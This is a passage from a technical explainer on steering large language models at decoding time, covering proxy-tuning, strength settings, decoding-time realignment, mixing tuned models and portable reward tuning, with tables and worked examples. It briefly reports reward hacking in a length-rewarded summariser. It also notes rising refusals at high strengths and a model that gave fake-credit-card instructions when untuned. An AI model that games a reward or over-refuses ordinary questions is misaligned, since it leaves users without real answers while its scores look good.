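A ready-made pair requires no training. For general instruction-following, Liu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and its chat version, which anyone could download. A pair trained for one task can do much better on that task. Untuned Llama 2 70B solved 9.6% of school arithmetic problems. It solved 32.0% when steered by the chat pair, and 53.9% when steered by a 7B model that Liu and colleagues had trained on about 7,500 worked solutions.

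Training the small model requires prompts paired with good answers in the format the user wants, because the offset transfers format as well as skill. Liu and colleagues used 88,000 training examples for trivia questions, but a useful model may need far fewer.

Xie and colleagues also tested plain proxy-tuning with smaller training sets, again using Llama 2 7B to steer the 13B model. On RTE, the untuned 13B model scored 47.7%, about the same as guessing. The steered model reached 57.8% with 100 training examples and 82.7% with the full set of about 2,500. On a test of common-sense questions, 120 examples raised the score only from 47.4% to 50.0%, while the full training set raised it to 75.4%. A hundred examples can therefore show whether tuning helps on a task, but they are unlikely to show how much it could help with more data.

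In the common-sense test, the small model trained on 120 examples scored 32.8% alone, so scarce data is one case where adding the large model clearly helps. Training on a large dataset takes substantial computing time even for a small model. Xie and colleagues report that training a 7B model on nearly 400,000 question pairs, with two passes through the data, took about 16 hours on six RTX 4090 graphics cards.

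### When the developer publishes no base version

Some developers release only a tuned model. That model can serve as the small base model, whereas subtracting a base model from another family would bring back the mismatch. The user tunes a copy of the released model further, and the offset then contains only the new tuning. The large model should already be able to follow instructions, because the offset won't add that ability.

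Two of the families that Xie and colleagues tested fit this description. They started from Mistral's instruction-tuned 7B model and from a 14B model that DeepSeek trained on outputs from its reasoning model R1. Plain proxy-tuning raised the larger or newer model's average from 77.2% to 81.9% for Mistral and from 79.3% to 87.5% for DeepSeek. The approach can therefore transfer training for a specific task, even though the small tuned models scored higher on their own. Preference training may transfer less well to a model that has already had it, as with the Llama 2 chat models that Zhou and colleagues steered.

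For general instruction-following, a pair from another developer is the better choice. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both the untuned and tuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, and ByteSampler lets them steer a model with a different vocabulary. Another option is to train a single reward network, as Chijiwa and colleagues do, which avoids running the small base model during generation.

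## Setting how strongly the small models steer the large one

The basic method adds the whole offset to the large base model's log-probabilities. Multiplying the offset by a strength α first lets the user apply more or less of the tuning:

score(y) = log P_L(y) + α · [log P_T(y) − log P_B(y)].

At a strength of 0 the large base model runs unsteered, and at 1 the formula gives the basic method. A negative strength weakens the tuned behaviour. This strength multiplier comes from *DExperts*, and Liu and colleagues left it out of their main proxy-tuning experiments for simplicity.

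### What the strength does to the probabilities

In product form the strength is an exponent on the ratio P_T/P_B. It acts as the inverse of the KL penalty, which is 1/α when β is 1. In the three-token example, where the ratios are 0.4, 2 and 1, the results are:

| Strength | Penalty | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from large base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | −0.342 | 0 |
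| 0.5 | 2 | 0.420 | 0.469 | 0.111 | −0.059 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.255 | 0.638 | 0.106 | 0.208 | 0.270 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.860 | 0.072 | 0.533 | 0.732 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.010 | 0.685 | 1.152 |

The reward here is the implicit reward, which equals the unscaled offset. Raising the strength from 0 to 0.5 increases the expected reward by 0.28 and the divergence from the large base model by 0.07. Raising it from 2 to 5 increases the expected reward by only 0.15 and the divergence by 0.42. High strengths therefore move the output far from the large base model for little extra reward, even when the reward is a good one.

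With greedy decoding, changing the strength α matters only where it changes the top token. The large base model makes B half as likely as A, and the offset multiplies the odds of B over A by 5^α, so B overtakes A at a strength of about 0.43. Any higher strength also selects B at this step. A small change in strength can still change the rest of the answer if it changes an early token.

As the strength grows without limit, all the probability moves to the token with the highest ratio of P_T to P_B. That token may have a low probability under both the large base model and the small tuned model.

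Some papers use the multiplier to scale a different difference. Xie and colleagues scale the large model's logits minus the small base model's, then add the result to the logits of the small model they are training. Setting the multiplier to 0 gives the small tuned model alone in their version, but the large base model alone in the version above. The two versions agree only at 1. At 0.5, the three-token example gives 0.228, 0.625 and 0.147 in their version, compared with 0.420, 0.469 and 0.111 in the version above. Anyone copying a value from a paper should check which difference it multiplies.

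Xie and colleagues trained with a weight of 0.8 on all their datasets, and they advise keeping the weight consistent between training and inference. They warn that too large a weight during training makes the small model rely on the large one's predictions, including its errors, and learn less from the training data.

### Two sweeps over the strength

Liu and colleagues varied the strength from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA and scored each answer for whether it was true and whether it was informative. Truthfulness kept rising with strength, but informativeness peaked at 0.4 and then fell, perhaps because a little instruction-tuning helps a model address the question, while too much makes it decline to answer.

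The two scores are not independent. A refusal counts as truthful because it makes no false claim, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by refusing every question. Part of the rise in truthfulness at high strengths may therefore come from refusals. Choosing the strength by truthfulness alone would have meant choosing the highest one tried.

Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *ProxyThinker*, applied the method to models that answer questions about images. They steered a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-VL, already tuned to follow instructions, with 7-billion-weight models that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Their default strength was 0.5, and they also tested values from 0.1 to 1.5, in steps of 0.1, on two sets of mathematics problems with pictures. They reported that values from 0.1 to 1.0 could noticeably improve on the large model alone.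 Near 1.5, accuracy moved towards that of the small tuned model.

With VL-Rethinker 7B as the small tuned model, the best strength beat the default on both sets:

| Problem set | Number of problems | Accuracy at 0.5 (%) | Accuracy at the best strength (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 3,040 | 39.2 | 40.3 |
| MathVerse | 3,940 | 55.1 | 57.2 |

These gains are probably a little too high, because the team chose the best of 15 strengths on the same problems they used to report its accuracy. On MathVision the gain is about 33 problems. The description of the method as "highly robust" to the strength also needs qualifying, because with another small tuned model, OpenVLThinker 7B, the default strength produced no gain on MathVerse.

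Xiao and colleagues say the drift at high strengths occurs because the small tuned model increasingly dominates, and they label that model's own accuracy as the result for an infinite strength. Under the formula, however, an infinite strength selects the token with the highest ratio, and in general no strength turns the combined distribution into the small tuned model's. The growing weight on errors in the offset could also produce similar accuracy. Whichever explanation is right, the large model's advantage over the small one shrank at high strengths.

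### Changing the penalty after training

Developers who tune a model with reinforcement learning have to choose the KL penalty before training, and testing another value normally means training again. Decoding-time realignment avoids this by changing the penalty as the model generates text. It comes from a different team, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. They combine the logits of a tuned model and its reference model as

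λ · tuned + (1 − λ) · reference,

which is the same as reference + λ · (tuned − reference). This is the strength formula with one model serving as both the large and the small base model, and λ is the strength. A λ of 1 reproduces the tuned model exactly, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond it.

The underlying proof applies to the probabilities of whole answers. If training reaches the exact optimum, models trained with different penalties all have the form P_ref · (P_T/P_ref)^λ, normalised, and differ only in λ, so one tuned model is enough to calculate the rest. The sampler normalises at each token instead of over whole answers, so it approximates this result, as the basic loop does.

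Liu, Guo and colleagues checked the approximation by comparing it with models retrained at each λ. In a toy task, they rewarded a small summarising model, T5-small, for writing summaries between 40 and 50 tokens long. At each λ, the realigned and retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar spreads of lengths. Summary quality fell as the length reward rose. This is a simple case of reward hacking, because a model could earn the reward by copying the article and cutting it off at the right length.

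Liu, Guo and colleagues then trained a larger model, T5-Large, to summarise Reddit posts with a penalty of 0.1. They tried six values of λ from 0.5 to 10, corresponding to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01, and used Google's PaLM 2 to compare summaries of 1,000 posts. The results for realigned and retrained models generally agreed, even for λ above 1. At some values above 1, the realigned model beat the one trained with a penalty of 0.1, which suggests that this penalty was too strong. Retraining with weaker penalties confirmed it. They therefore recommend using realignment to find a promising penalty and then retraining only at that value.

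These experiments are the best evidence that the strength acts as an inverse penalty in practice as well as in theory. They do not test a small pair steering a larger model, where the offset may differ from the one the large model would have learned from tuning. Changing the strength cannot correct this difference because doing so scales the right and wrong parts of the offset together.

Two demonstrations show what happens when λ is too high. When asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr 7B gave instructions at a λ of 0 and refused clearly at 1. At 10 it still refused, but words ran together and sentences began to break down. In the other, PaLM 2 was told to rewrite arguments for and against forgiving student debt without adding anything. At a λ of 0.011 it added a claim about low-income borrowers. At 2 it kept to the arguments, and at 5 it copied them word for word, with stray characters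 in between. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies realignment to image generators and reports a similar pattern. Above a λ of 1, the images were less attractive and had artefacts resembling reward hacking.

### Mixing several kinds of tuning

A user with several small tuned models can give each its own strength. If they all come from the same small base model, the score is

log P_L(y) + α₁ · [log P_T1(y) − log P_B(y)] + α₂ · [log P_T2(y) − log P_B(y)],

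with a further term for each additional model. Mitchell and colleagues used this form for their mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights that summed to 1. They trained the two small models on separate parts of Anthropic's collection of human preferences, one rated for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. For each mixture, GPT-4 estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied and whether the response was harmful. Plotting one measure against the other lets the user decide how much harm to accept for a given amount of help.

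The sum of the weights matters because different kinds of tuning often share some effects, such as teaching a model to answer in a conversational format. Suppose the helpful model's ratios for A, B and C are 0.4, 2 and 1, and the harmless model's are 0.4, 1 and 2.5. Both make A less likely, but one promotes B and the other promotes C. Starting from the large base model's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the two mixtures are:

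| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.292 | 0.516 | 0.192 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.101 | 0.634 | 0.264 |

When the weights sum to 1, the shared change applies once, and A's ratio stays at 0.4. With two weights of 1, it applies twice, and A's ratio falls to 0.16, as if the strength for that change were 2. Adding several offsets at full strength can therefore apply the change they share too strongly, even if no single weight is high.

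The reference model and the penalty can take other forms. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive a way to combine tuned models for a family of penalties that includes KL divergence. Their method picks each token from a weighted combination of the models' predictions. With three objectives weighted equally, it achieved 12.8% more overall reward than merging the models' weights into one network. They also combined three models of different sizes, each tuned for a different aim such as safety or coding. They point out that a user can try new weightings quickly, without assembling a new mixture of training data.

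### When the ratios explode

The offset is least reliable for tokens to which both small models assign very low probability. Such tokens almost never appear in that position during training, so training does little to determine whether a model gives them a probability of one in a hundred thousand or one in a hundred million. If the two small models differ by that much, the ratio is 1,000, and the loop treats it as a large effect of tuning.

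In this invented case, X and Y are sensible continuations and Q is a nonsensical one:

| | X | Y | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.599 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Small base model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00000001 |
| Small tuned model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.00001 |
| Ratio, small tuned to small base | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1,000 |
| Combined, strength 0.5 | 0.628 | 0.342 | 0.030 |
| Combined, strength 1 | 0.353 | 0.157 | 0.490 |
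| Combined, strength 2 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.999 |

None of the three models gives Q more than a 0.1% chance, yet Q becomes the most likely token at a strength of 1. The strength is an exponent, so doubling it squares the bad ratio, from 1,000 to a million. Halving it reduces the ratio to about 32 and leaves Q with a 3% chance, which is still too high for a sampler that draws hundreds of tokens per answer.

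Mitchell and colleagues tested a remedy based on the second grouping of the sum, in which the small tuned model's probability is multiplied by the ratio of the large base model to the small base model. For Q this ratio is 100,000. Their rule works as follows:

1. Rank the tokens by the small tuned model's probability.
2. Take the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities sum to more than a threshold, such as 0.95.
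3. Apply the usual formula to the tokens in the set.
4. For every other token, replace the ratio of large to small base model with 1, so that the small tuned model's own probability stands.
5. Normalise as usual.

In the example, the set contains X and Y. Q is outside it, keeps its weight of 0.00001, and ends with about that probability. Ordinary top-p sampling would instead set the probability of every token outside the set, including Q, to zero.

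Using the small tuned model's ranking also protects tokens that tuning was meant to introduce, such as the four hash signs in the arithmetic experiments.

The results for Llama 2 were mixed. GPT-4 counted the factual errors and scored the helpfulness of the answers:

| Threshold | Errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
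| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

Only the 0.95 threshold reduced errors. Each test set in the paper has 256 prompts, so a fall from 0.300 to 0.289 would mean about three fewer errors, which could easily be chance. The two lower thresholds increased errors by about a sixth, probably because they exclude the large model from more decisions. If the correct name or date falls outside the small tuned model's top tokens, the large model's knowledge can no longer raise its probability. The helpfulness scores barely changed.

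Mitchell and colleagues describe the improvements from truncation as mild and note that the version without it did relatively well. Truncation at 0.95 is therefore reasonable to try if nonsensical tokens appear in the output, but there is little reason to use it by default. Lowering the strength also reduces the problem, but it weakens the useful part of the offset too.

### A different strength at every token

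With a fixed strength, the multiplier is the same for a step of reasoning as for a name copied from the question. Some recent methods instead train a small network to set the weights at each token. The published examples mix whole models instead of using a small pair's offset, so they offer indirect evidence about inference-time tuning.

*TARo* (Rai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a large model's logits with those of a model trained to prefer correct steps in mathematical solutions. A small network, the router, takes both sets of logits as input and outputs a weight α between 0 and 1. The combined logits are (1 − α) times the large model's plus α times the other model's. The router learns weights that make the tokens of good reference answers more likely, so nobody has to label the right weight for each token. An optional term in the training loss discourages weights near 0.5.

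The comparison with a fixed weight of 0.5 gives these percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Large model | Large model alone | Mathematics model alone | Fixed weight of 0.5 | Weight set per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.0 | 47.2 | 49.2 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 60.8 | 24.2 | 56.4 | 64.8 |

For Qwen, the fixed weight made the large model worse, but the router improved it with the help of a much weaker model. In a separate test, setting one weight for each prompt scored 33.2%, compared with 49.6% for setting one for each token. The router gave the mathematics model high weights at tokens such as "Step" and "cases", and low weights at words from the problem such as "students" and "profit". Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on arithmetic problems. The offset raised the probability of the chosen token by an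 average of 0.131 on the left side of equations, where the reasoning happens, and by 0.056 on the right.

The router sometimes steered the large model when it should not have. On AlpacaEval, Qwen scored 33.6% by itself, 18.9% with the fixed weight and 21.6% with the router. A user whose prompts go beyond the small model's speciality would have done better without steering.

*DLLG* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) combines three models of equal size from one family: a general model, a mathematics model and a coding model. It trains its network on simpler information, namely whether each model answered each of about 24,000 training problems correctly. The network is a gate built on a model with half a billion parameters. It learns to predict, at every token of the reference answer, whether each model got the problem right, using the three models' internal activations. During generation,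 these predictions serve as the weights on the models' logits, and they need not sum to 1.

With models of 1.5 billion parameters, the gate averaged 49.63% over eight benchmarks, compared with 46.55% for equal weighting and 48.29% for the best competing method, which picks one model for each prompt. With models of half a billion parameters, the gate beat equal weighting by only about one point. Li, Zhang and colleagues used small subsets of several benchmarks, including 128 arithmetic problems, so the smaller differences are uncertain. In one coding problem they examined, the gate gave more weight to the mathematics model during the early reasoning and to the coding model once the program began.

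These results make a per-token strength for the offset look promising. But the gate in *DLLG* needs activations, which a private model does not expose, and both methods add a network to train. A router that takes only logits as input, as in *TARo*, is easier to combine with the loop. Rai and colleagues also reused their router from the smaller models on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 14B without retraining it, and the results were still better than those of the large models alone.

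### Choosing a strength

A strength of 1 is the natural starting point, because it is the value at which the small pair reproduces its own tuning. Whether another value is better depends on the task and the models. Rai and colleagues found that the best fixed weight in their setting varied substantially between tasks and model families, so a value from one project may not suit another. The following procedure uses held-out data, meaning prompts that played no part in tuning the small model:

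1. Collect a few hundred prompts that resemble the intended use, and keep a second set aside for the final measurement. Fix the prompt formats, the sampling temperature and any truncation.
2. Score the large base model alone and the small tuned model alone. The combination has to beat both to be worth running.
3. Score strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Record the task score and at least one measure of possible damage, such as the share of refusals, the length of the answers or the number that never stop.
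4. Compare the best candidate with a strength of 1, prompt by prompt. Count the prompts it gains, which were wrong at 1 and are now right, and the prompts it loses.
5. Move away from 1 only if the net gain is too large to be chance. Among strengths that score about the same, prefer the lowest, which stays closest to the large base model.
6. Measure the chosen strength once on the second set, and report that figure.

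Suppose that lowering the strength from 1 to 0.5 gains 24 prompts and loses 15. If each of those 39 changes were a coin toss, a difference of at least nine in either direction would occur about one time in five, so the evidence for changing the strength is weak. *LAPO* (2026), a training method that mixes the predictions of two models, uses a similar count to adjust its mixing weight automatically. After each training step, it compares answers to the validation prompts with and without the mixture. It sets the weight above one half if the gains exceed the losses by more than a preset margin, and at one half or below otherwise.

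When the strength is too low, the output still resembles an untuned model's. It may continue the question with more questions, ignore the required format or run on until it reaches the length limit. When the strength is too high, refusals and stock phrases become more common, the model may copy long passages from the prompt, and eventually words run together or stray symbols appear. It is also a warning sign if the average offset rises while the task score falls, because the outputs are then gaining implicit reward without becoming better answers.

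If the best strength is close to 0, the small pair contributes little and the large model could probably be used alone. If the steered model doesn't beat the small tuned model at any strength tried, a finer sweep is unlikely to help much. At a strength of 1, it failed to do so in several of the coding and classification experiments. Liu and colleagues say users can adjust the strength for each application, but this only scales what the small model learned, so correcting a poor offset requires a different small pair or more tuning data.

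## Training one reward model in place of the pair of small models

Portable reward tuning, the method of Chijiwa and colleagues, replaces the two small models with a single explicit reward model. Given the text so far, this model outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the loop adds these scores in place of the offset. The loop then runs two models instead of three, but the reward model has to be trained first.

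### Training the reward inside the sum

Training requires a small base model and a set of prompts with good answers. The reward model is a second network, usually the same size as the small base model. At each position in a training answer, the procedure is:

1. Run the small base model on the text so far and take its log-probability for every token.
2. Run the reward model on the same text to get a reward for every token.
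3. Add the two lists and apply softmax, which gives the combined distribution.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the combined probability of the token that actually comes next in the training answer.
5. Adjust the reward model's weights to reduce the loss, leaving the small base model's weights alone.

Portable reward tuning uses the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning and trains the same number of weights. The only difference is that it adds a fixed list of log-probabilities to the model's outputs before the softmax. Consistent proxy tuning also trains a model whose output is one term in a sum, but that sum includes the large model's logits, while portable reward tuning doesn't use the large model in training.

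In the three-token example, the small base model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose B is the correct next token and all the rewards are zero, so the loss is −log 0.3, or 1.204. The loss falls fastest if B's reward rises in proportion to 0.7, which is 1 minus its probability, while the rewards for A and C fall in proportion to their probabilities, 0.5 and 0.2. Setting the rewards to −0.5, 0.7 and −0.2 changes the combined probabilities to 0.283, 0.564 and 0.153 and cuts the loss to 0.573. Actual training changes the network's weights, so an update for one piece of text also shifts the rewards for other text.

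Chijiwa and colleagues show why one can describe this as learning a reward. The gain in the correct token's log-probability cannot exceed the gap between its reward and the average reward under the small base model. In the example, the gain is 0.631 and the gap is 0.78. Reducing the loss therefore forces the correct answer's reward above that average. They compare this to training a reward model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with the small base model's predictions as the rejected answers.

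The theory allows the reward to be divided by a KL penalty coefficient. Chijiwa and colleagues set this coefficient to 1 because the network can learn rewards of any size. A user can still multiply the learned reward by a strength factor during generation.

### The starting weights

Chijiwa and colleagues initialize the reward model with the small base model's weights. Before training, the rewards are therefore the small base model's logits, and adding them to that model's output doubles its logits. In the example, this changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Adding the untrained rewards to the large base model's logits would change its probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.732, 0.220 and 0.049. A pair of small models has no such effect before tuning, because the two models are identical and their offset is zero.

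Training would remove the duplicate if it fitted the data perfectly, but some of it may remain for tokens that rarely appear in the training data. This could help with nonsensical tokens, which would keep their very low scores, whereas the ratio between a pair of small models can become very large for them. But it could also hurt predictions of rare names and facts that only the large model has learned, since the reward would still reflect the small model's low scores for them. Chijiwa and colleagues did not measure how much of the duplicate remains after training. Initializing the reward network's final layer to zero would be a simple way to avoid the problem.

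### Attaching the reward to another model

To generate text with a different base model:

1. Run the new base model on the text so far and take its log-probabilities.
2. Run the trained reward model on the same text.
3. Add the two lists and apply softmax.
4. Choose a token, append it to both contexts and repeat.

The new base model must share the reward model's vocabulary or, for image classification, its set of labels. It can differ in size, architecture or training history. In the tests on language models, dropping the third model cut the time per token by 7% to 30%.

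### Why a reward can express whatever fine-tuning can

In principle, replacing fine-tuning with reward training does not limit what the small model can learn. Tuned models and rewards match one to one, so a reward model that learned the implicit reward of a small tuned model would reproduce that model exactly.

That match holds when models and rewards can be arbitrary functions, but a real network has a limited size. The ideal reward is the difference between the outputs of two networks. One network of the same size may not be able to represent it, and even if it can, training may not find it. The experiments are somewhat reassuring, since on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the reward model matched ordinary fine-tuning when it stayed attached to the model it had trained with.

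### How far behaviour moves when the base model changes

The √ε bound on the effect of changing the base model depends on ε and C. Here ε is an upper limit on the KL divergence between the old and new base models, with the average taken over the old model's probabilities, and C is an upper limit on the ratio of the largest exponentiated reward to the average one.

Chijiwa and colleagues' proof splits the divergence between the original tuned distribution and the steered one into two parts. One measures how differently the two base models treat the tokens that tuning favours, and the other is the change in the normaliser. They bound the first part by C times ε, but this step is wrong, as the three-token example shows. There C is 2 and ε is 0.0475, so the first part should be at most 0.095, but it is 0.102. The error comes from tokens that the new base model favours more than the old one did,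 which contribute negative terms. Fortunately the conclusion survives. Bounding the positive terms separately gives a total of at most

C · (ε + √(2ε)),

which still shrinks in proportion to √ε.

The bound is too loose to predict how a particular update will turn out. In the example, the bound is 0.71, while the actual divergence is 0.04. The bound also depends heavily on C, which can be very large for a language model. If tuning raises a token's probability from one in a million to 0.9, as it might for a new formatting mark, C is at least 900,000 and the bound is uninformative.

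### Discouraging extreme rewards

A second piece of theory concerns how well one reward works across many base models. Chijiwa and colleagues imagine drawing base models at random from a distribution 𝒫. Attaching the reward to each one gives a new distribution of models, 𝒬. A standard theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how badly a learned predictor can do on new data, then says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

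average error on new inputs ≤ average error on training inputs + √[(KL(𝒬 ‖ 𝒫) + log(1/δ) + (5/2) log m + 8) / (2m − 1)],

where m is the number of training inputs. If the reward is the same for every token, attaching it changes nothing, so 𝒬 equals 𝒫 and the divergence is zero. Chijiwa and colleagues conclude that flatter rewards should work better on new base models, though they acknowledge that nobody can compute the divergence.

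The theorem gives weaker support for this than it first appears to. If 𝒫 covers only a handful of released models, a non-constant reward will generally turn them into models with zero probability under 𝒫. The divergence is then infinite, however little each model's predictions change, so the bound is vacuous.

The idea leads to a practical adjustment called entropy maximisation. Applying softmax to the rewards alone gives a distribution over the tokens, and its entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. The new loss subtracts a coefficient times this entropy from the usual cross-entropy loss, so it favours rewards that are closer together. If the coefficient were too large, the rewards would be too similar to steer the frozen model.

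Chijiwa and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.00001 to 0.1 on a set of flower photographs. Higher values generally made the reward model less accurate at classifying images on its own, but accuracy did not fall when it was combined with a base model, and sometimes improved. They saw the same pattern with Llama and Qwen models on GSM8K. However, the best coefficient depended on the task and the models, and they say the technique may not yet be practical.

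In a talk in July 2025, Chijiwa and colleagues suggested that a flatter reward has fewer quirks and corrects the base model only where necessary. This fits the concern about the starting weights, since a reward model that can answer well on its own has probably kept knowledge that the base model should supply. The regulariser may remove some of this duplicated knowledge, although the experiments do not isolate the cause.

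### The language experiments

For the language tests, Chijiwa and colleagues trained each reward model on Tulu v2, a large collection of instructions and responses, going through the data twice on eight A100 graphics processors. They then attached it to other models with the same vocabulary:

| Reward trained with | Attached to |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B |
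| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B |
| Falcon3 1B | Falcon3 3B, 7B and 10B |
| Qwen2 0.5B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B |

They compared their method with the untuned large model, emulated fine-tuning and a directly instruction-tuned large model. On GSM8K and IFEval, they report accuracy comparable to that of emulated fine-tuning. According to their July 2025 talk, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with the reward model beat the corresponding untuned models on GSM8K and came close to the instruction-tuned ones. Larger base models scored higher. A reward model trained with Qwen2 0.5B also improved the Qwen2.5 models on both tests, the case that most resembles a real upgrade.

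The accuracy results are in bar charts without exact scores, so it is hard to tell whether "comparable" means a difference of half a point or several points. The largest steered model had 14 billion weights. The results are reasonable evidence that one reward model can replace the pair at these sizes, but they can't show which is more accurate.

In one example, a reward trained on Llama 3.2 1B led the larger Llama 3 8B to show its working. The problem says that James has 6 more candies than Robert, John has twice as many as Robert, and John has 54, then asks how many more John has than James. The untuned 8B model answered only "18", while the steered model worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 21. After "R = 27. James has", the untuned model's top choice for the next token was "33", the result of the sum, while the steered model's was "6", the start of writing the sum out.

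In their second example, Gerald and Julia divide $100 in the ratio 3:2, and Gerald spends $10 of his share. The steered model correctly answered that Gerald had $50 left, but it also set up a meaningless equation and concluded that Julia had $20, when she had $40. GSM8K checks only the final answer, so it would count this response as correct. A higher score could therefore partly reflect the habit of writing out steps, whether or not the steps make sense.

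The reward failed most clearly in code generation. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it helped the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, but Falcon3 7B and 10B scored lower than they did untuned. Chijiwa and colleagues point out that tuning had barely improved the 1B model's coding, and they believe the reward had learned no coding skill and acted as noise in the larger models. The same could happen with a small pair, so it makes sense to check that tuning improved the small model at the relevant skill before using the pair to steer a larger model.

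### The image experiments

Image classification isolates the effect of changing the base model, because each image gets one label and no per-token approximation is needed. Chijiwa and colleagues used versions of CLIP with different architectures and training data. They kept the final classification layer fixed, trained the rest of the network for 2,000 steps, and tested on eight datasets, including images of cars, aircraft, flowers and satellite scenes.

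In their talk, they describe training a reward on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, with a model that had learned from 400 million image–text pairs. When they attached the reward to a model of the same architecture trained on 2 billion pairs, it did as well as direct fine-tuning and emulated fine-tuning. When the new model had a larger architecture, it did slightly worse than direct fine-tuning but still better than the untuned model. One would expect this order if a reward transfers best between models that make similar predictions.

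### Other ways to train a single steering model

Softmax turns the output of any token-level reward model into a next-token distribution. Applying the reward to the frozen model therefore means multiplying the two models' distributions and normalising the result. Several other methods use the same or a similar calculation and differ mainly in how they train the small network.

*Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)* (2023) predates both emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning. It trains a small language model, the adapter, so that the text it produces in combination with a frozen base model scores highly on a reward function. The user must be able to score finished text automatically but doesn't need examples of good answers. The method therefore suits goals that are easier to check than to demonstrate, such as avoiding toxic language.

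*GenARM* (2024) learns from human preferences. A conventional reward model gives a complete answer one score, which is no direct help in choosing the next token. *GenARM* instead trains an autoregressive reward model, a language model whose log-probabilities serve as the token rewards. An answer's reward is their sum:

r(y) = Σ log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t),

where π_r is the reward model, x is the prompt and y_<t is the answer before token t. Training raises this total for the answer that raters preferred, relative to the one they rejected. Direct preference optimisation uses a similar loss, but its reward is the log-ratio between the tuned model and its reference. *GenARM* has no reference model in the ratio, so there is nothing to subtract during generation.

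The raters compare only complete answers, so the training data doesn't show which tokens made them prefer one answer to another. *GenARM* illustrates the token rewards with one harmless and one harmful response. The rewards look sensible in both, but two examples are too few to show that they usually do.

With the pair of small models, someone balancing helpfulness against harmlessness would need a tuned model for each aim, plus the small base model. *GenARM* combines separate reward models, weighted by the user's priorities, so each aim still requires another model. *PARM* (2025) trains a single reward model with an adjustable set of parameters for the different aims, and the user's weights determine the mixture. *UniARM* (2026) continues this work towards one unified reward model.

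Kim, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoner*, train a reasoning module using rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Training converts the single reward for each answer into guidance for each token, and the module's logits are then added to the frozen model's. They report that modules trained with small models can guide much larger ones from the same family, and that the method also works for medical reasoning and for models that handle images. Unlike portable reward tuning, it doesn't require worked solutions to imitate, but the module has to find some correct answers during training to learn from.

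All these networks score tokens without using the large model's predictions. *Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning* (2025) compares this arrangement, which it calls residual, with a "cascade" in which the small network also takes the large model's logits as input. A cascade can adapt its correction when the new base model makes different predictions from the old one. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, it could leave the choice of city unchanged because the large model already favours the correct one. But the small network in a cascade has to wait for the large model at every token, whereas a residual network can run at the same time as the large model. The paper reports transfer between model sizes, to models with further pretraining, and to model families with different vocabularies, sometimes with results that match full fine-tuning.

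### When to train a reward instead of using a pair

A ready-made pair is better when another developer has done tuning that the user couldn't repeat. The Llama 2 chat models, for example, learned from human ratings that Meta did not release. Portable reward tuning requires the training answers, so it can't recreate that tuning from the published models alone. A pair also includes a small tuned model that can run by itself, and running it alone was the best option in several of the coding and classification tests. With portable reward tuning, the small tuned model exists only as the sum of the small base model and the reward, so running it takes two networks.

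A trained reward makes more sense when the user has suitable data and would have to tune a small model anyway. In the image experiments, each training step took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning, but each token or image processed afterwards requires running one fewer model. This saving matters most to users who will generate a lot of text or expect to reuse the same tuning across several releases of a base model. If the data consists of preferences or automatic scores instead of good answers, an autoregressive reward model or a policy adapter is a better fit.

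NTT (2025), the Japanese company where Chijiwa and colleagues work, suggests also using the reward to preview the effect of retraining. A team could attach its existing reward to a new base model and see how much performance on the specialised task improves before paying for a full training run. A good result would be encouraging, but a bad one would be harder to interpret, because the reward might have transferred poorly to a model that would respond well to direct tuning.

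Teams with access to the new model's weights can also use PorTAL, which learns a task once across several base models and then fits only a thin connecting layer for each new one. Geist (2026), writing for the company Ramp, gives the company's own figures: PorTAL keeps about 98% of the improvement from ordinary adapter training on a new model in the same family, and about 94% across families. Unlike a portable reward, the method still requires some training for each new model.

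## What it costs at inference and how the cost is reduced

Every token requires one forward pass, or run of the network, through the large base model and one through each small model. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Llama 2 70B therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, and a pair of 7B models adds 28 billion, so the total is 1.2 times that of the large model alone. When the same pair steers a 13B model, the total is about 2.1 times that of the 13B model alone. In practice, the simplest implementations slow generation by more than these ratios.

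### Measured time

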